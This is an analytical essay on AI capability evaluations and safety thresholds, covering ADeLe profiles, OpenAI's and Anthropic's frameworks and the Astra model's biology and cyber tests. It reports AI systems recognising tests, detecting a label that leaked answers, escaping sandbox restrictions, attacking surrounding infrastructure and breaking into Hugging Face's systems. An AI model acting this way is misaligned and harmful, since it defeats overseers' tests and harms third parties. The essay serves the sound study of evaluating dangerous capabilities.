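If abilities develop unevenly, another option is to report several of them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe rates every test question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A rating of 0 means the question doesn't require the ability, and 5 or more means it requires a great deal. Written descriptions define the levels, and a language model assigns the ratings.

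The model then answers the questions, and its ability on each scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives the model a profile of 18 values. Because the scales describe the questions and not how other models performed on them, adding a new model doesn't change the old profiles, whereas it can change old ECI scores.

A simplified example with two abilities shows what a single number can miss:

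| | Logical reasoning | Specialist knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Needed for the task | 3 | 3 | |

The models tie on average, but A will probably fail because it lacks the knowledge. A threshold on the average would treat them alike.

The ratings can also show that a test is badly designed. Zhou and colleagues applied them to 20 benchmarks and found that many depended on abilities other than those they were supposed to measure, or covered only a narrow range of difficulty. The ratings are therefore a useful check before anyone chooses a threshold on a benchmark.

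Profiles also have weaknesses. The designers chose the 18 scales, and the language model that assigns the ratings can make mistakes. The questions come from existing benchmarks, so the method can't measure skills those benchmarks leave out, such as noticing a problem halfway through a month-long project. Anyone who wants to set a threshold also has to choose which abilities matter for the claim and justify a level for each, instead of choosing one cut score.

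## Can benchmark scores serve as alarms for dangerous capabilities?

Unlike a premature announcement of AGI, which can be retracted, releasing a dangerous model because its test scores looked low may cause harm that the developer can't undo. Several developers have therefore set out in advance what they will do when a model reaches a certain level of capability, and they use tests to judge when it has.

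### Levels that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels in each of three areas. At the High level, a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it creates a new kind of threat.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people |
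| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

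High models generally need safeguards before release, while Critical models need them even during development.

None of these definitions includes a score. OpenAI links them to tests by choosing "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. After automated tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials. The group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

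The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't describe the capability tests in detail or specify the safeguards for Critical models. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels.

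Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work in a similar way, with stricter safeguards taking effect automatically when a model crossed a capability threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training if the safeguards were not ready. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that models had come close to some thresholds, but nobody could establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one.

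Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now relies more on regular reports about overall risk. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes reports every three to six months, a public plan for future safety work, and points at which senior leaders or the board can veto a large advance in capabilities. The policy still has thresholds, but they can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

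The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that limit, using criteria in Annex XIII that include benchmark results and the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. The annex doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what score would count.

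Developers can estimate the computing power a model will need before training begins, and this measure can't saturate or leak. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods produce more capable models from the same computing power.

### What a low score can rule out

Suppose an attack requires a particular skill and a test measures that skill well. If a model scores low despite strong elicitation, it probably can't carry out the attack. If it scores high, it has that skill, so the test can no longer help rule out the attack, but the model may still lack other skills the attack requires.

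Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the quality of the test. In these invented examples, the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test:

| | Dangerous models that score low | Harmless models that score low | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, strong elicitation | 5% | 60% | 2% | 37% |
| Weak elicitation | 40% | 60% | 14% | 27% |
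| Saturated test | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

A low score on the good test reduces the probability that a model is dangerous to a tenth of what it was before the test, but a model with a high score is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. Almost every model gets a high score on the saturated test, so the result doesn't change that probability. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes low scores less reassuring.

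### Astra's biology tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both kinds of reasoning. For the High level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge. On three of them, the threshold is roughly the 80th-percentile score of human experts. On the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
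|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so it counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities. Astra crossed the third threshold only because of this rule. The two scores imply that it refused 16 of the 60 questions, and it would have had to answer at least ten of those correctly to cross the threshold without the rule. The rule makes false alarms more likely and misses less likely, which is reasonable for a safety test.

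Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. The company acknowledges that laboratory trials could change this conclusion, and the biology trial described earlier found no clear benefit for novices using older models. OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated and is considering retiring them.

OpenAI used low scores to rule out danger at the Critical level. It ran four tests of biological prediction, based largely on unpublished experiments, on a version of Astra that rarely refuses requests. Astra missed all four thresholds. Its best scores on three tests were 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, 0.40 against 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75. On the fourth, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40.

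These failures are fairly good evidence that Astra is not an expert designer of biological systems. It is less clear whether they rule out the Critical level, because OpenAI set the thresholds through internal discussion and expert advice, and says most of them were difficult to set. The tests also concern design, which is only part of the definition of the Critical level. A model could reach that level by running a whole engineering process with laboratory equipment, even if it were poor at predicting how a mutation affects a protein.

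SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra independently, found larger gains on some longer tasks. When it asked models to reproduce published AI systems for biology, the version of Astra that rarely refuses reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On one of OpenAI's four prediction tests, the two models scored almost the same.

A test that OpenAI is retiring shows that a very low score can be misleading. Astra scored 0% at identifying which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Random guessing would score 20%, so the zero probably reflects how the model answered or how the test was scored. OpenAI also found that a label in the test software revealed that only one candidate was correct, and that some earlier versions of the model had detected the label.

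### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. This was less than the halt that the framework prescribes for Critical models without specified safeguards, but OpenAI had not yet confirmed the level.

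It did so 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The evidence in that announcement and in the system card was a mixture of scores and supervised trials:

| Evidence | Type | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in a browser component | Score | 100%, possibly inflated by contamination |
| OpenAI's newer version, 20 recently disclosed flaws | Score | Far more successful than GPT-5.6 Sol; also used two unknown flaws |
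| SRE-Bench, analysing programs without their source code | Score | 99.2% in up to four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol |
| Sandbox Bench, escaping restrictions in software | Score | 10 of 22 targets, compared with 1 for Sol |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular | Score | 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol |
| Attack on a browser | Expert-led trial | Success after 29 hours, then on the official release after 12 more |
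| Attack on an operating system | Expert-led trial | Success within 12 hours |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence by itself. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw that it had learned in training. OpenAI sensibly responded by building a version of the benchmark with flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra also scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the original benchmark could not have distinguished it from a much stronger model.

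The trials came closer to the definition of Critical. Experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas or steering its research. In the browser trial, they found that Astra had first succeeded against a version without some of the usual protections, so they asked it to attack the official release as well. Automatic scoring might have omitted this check.

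Even these results don't fully meet the definition, which requires attacks on "many" well-protected systems. The two trials covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular found successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but OpenAI reports that Irregular saw none on fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in its hardest category.

OpenAI's decision was therefore a judgement that the evidence was close enough. That seems justified, because waiting for many more successful attacks would have meant developing the model for longer without the stricter safeguards.

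### When the tests run out

A test can quickly stop being useful for ruling out a danger. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI had retired its exercises of this kind by the time it published Astra's system card in September 2026, because they were saturated.

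Developers can write harder tests, run trials or rely more on people's judgement. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 said the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools would enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

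A survey can cover work that no benchmark includes, such as choosing a promising experiment. But developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed, and employees may have an interest in the answer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for assessing such dangers was breaking down. He did not expect the process to give reliable answers for the next major model.

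OpenAI still uses scores for this area. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. That score was below the indicative threshold for High. But with only 41 bugs, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the result alone could not rule out a true success rate of 90%. The test also measures only one part of research, whereas the High level concerns a model's effect on every researcher's work.

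Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met when AI has doubled the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not relied on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

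As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. No benchmark score could have shown whether the pace of that research had changed, because such a change is visible only in hindsight. Anthropic's use of a forecast lets the alarm come earlier but makes it harder for outsiders to check.

### A 32-step attack

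The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, runs a test in which the important result is whether a model finishes the whole task. The model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps.

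Finishing a long chain of steps like this one is far harder than one might expect from the average. A model that can't recover from failures will finish 19% of its attempts if it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and 72% if it succeeds 99% of the time. An attacker who stops at step 22 may still cause damage, but doesn't control the network.

The full attack is a better alarm than a score on separate exercises because it also tests whether the model can combine its skills over a long period. A single success is informative if the model didn't exploit a fault in the simulation. The success rate is harder to estimate, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The number of completed steps gives an earlier warning because it can rise for months before any model finishes the attack.

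The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and triggering security alerts carried no penalty. Completing the simulation therefore shows that a model can take over a poorly defended network of this kind. OpenAI's Critical level requires success against well-protected targets, so this test alone could not show that a model has reached that level.

### Capability is only part of the risk

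In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, the highest level, and it says Astra was not involved. The harm was far below what the framework defines as severe, but the incident showed that a model below Critical could attack a real company.

OpenAI later built a simulation in which models could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A capability score alone would have wrongly ranked Astra as the greater risk in this respect.

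Safeguards also affect the risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, at least one in a series of ten would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time, before counting protections outside the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability, resistance to misuse and the developer's openness separately, and fixing the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, a developer could average a worrying capability score with a good refusal score and report a reassuring result.

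### False alarms, misses and an early line

A false alarm triggers safeguards that a model doesn't need, which wastes computing power and can deprive users of help with legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including finding and repairing security flaws.

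A miss can cost much more. Suppose that a model has probability p of being dangerous, that a dangerous model without safeguards has probability m of causing a disaster, and that safeguards prevent a share r of such disasters. If a disaster costs L and the safeguards cost C, they are worth having when

p × m × r × L > C

If a disaster would cost $200 billion, safeguards cost $1 billion, m is 10% and r is 50%, the safeguards are worth their cost whenever p is above 10%. In the earlier example, a low score with strong elicitation reduced p to 2%, so the developer could leave the safeguards out. With weak elicitation, the same score left p at 14%, so the developer should keep them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should often act even when a model is probably harmless.

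Fast progress is another reason to set the line early, because an alarm that sounds when the danger arrives leaves no time to prepare. In the units of the item response model, the rise from 27% to 76% on OpenAI's hacking exercise is about 0.7 a month. At that pace, if the danger began at 90% and safeguards took two months to build, the alarm would have to sound at about 68%. The two scores came from different models, one of them specialised in programming, so the real pace is uncertain. Axios reports that OpenAI planned for each new model as though it could reach the High level, which avoids having to predict when one will.

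The main argument against setting the line very early is that developers may stop obeying it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the end of the company's automatic pause by arguing that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace. His argument is serious if competitors are close behind. But it applies to almost any burdensome safeguard, so a company that accepts it can always find a reason to continue.

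In his other post on the policy, Zvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made later agreements between developers and governments harder. He also credits the company's original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that later entered California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws can make it harder for a developer to abandon its framework quietly, but they still let the developer choose the capability thresholds.
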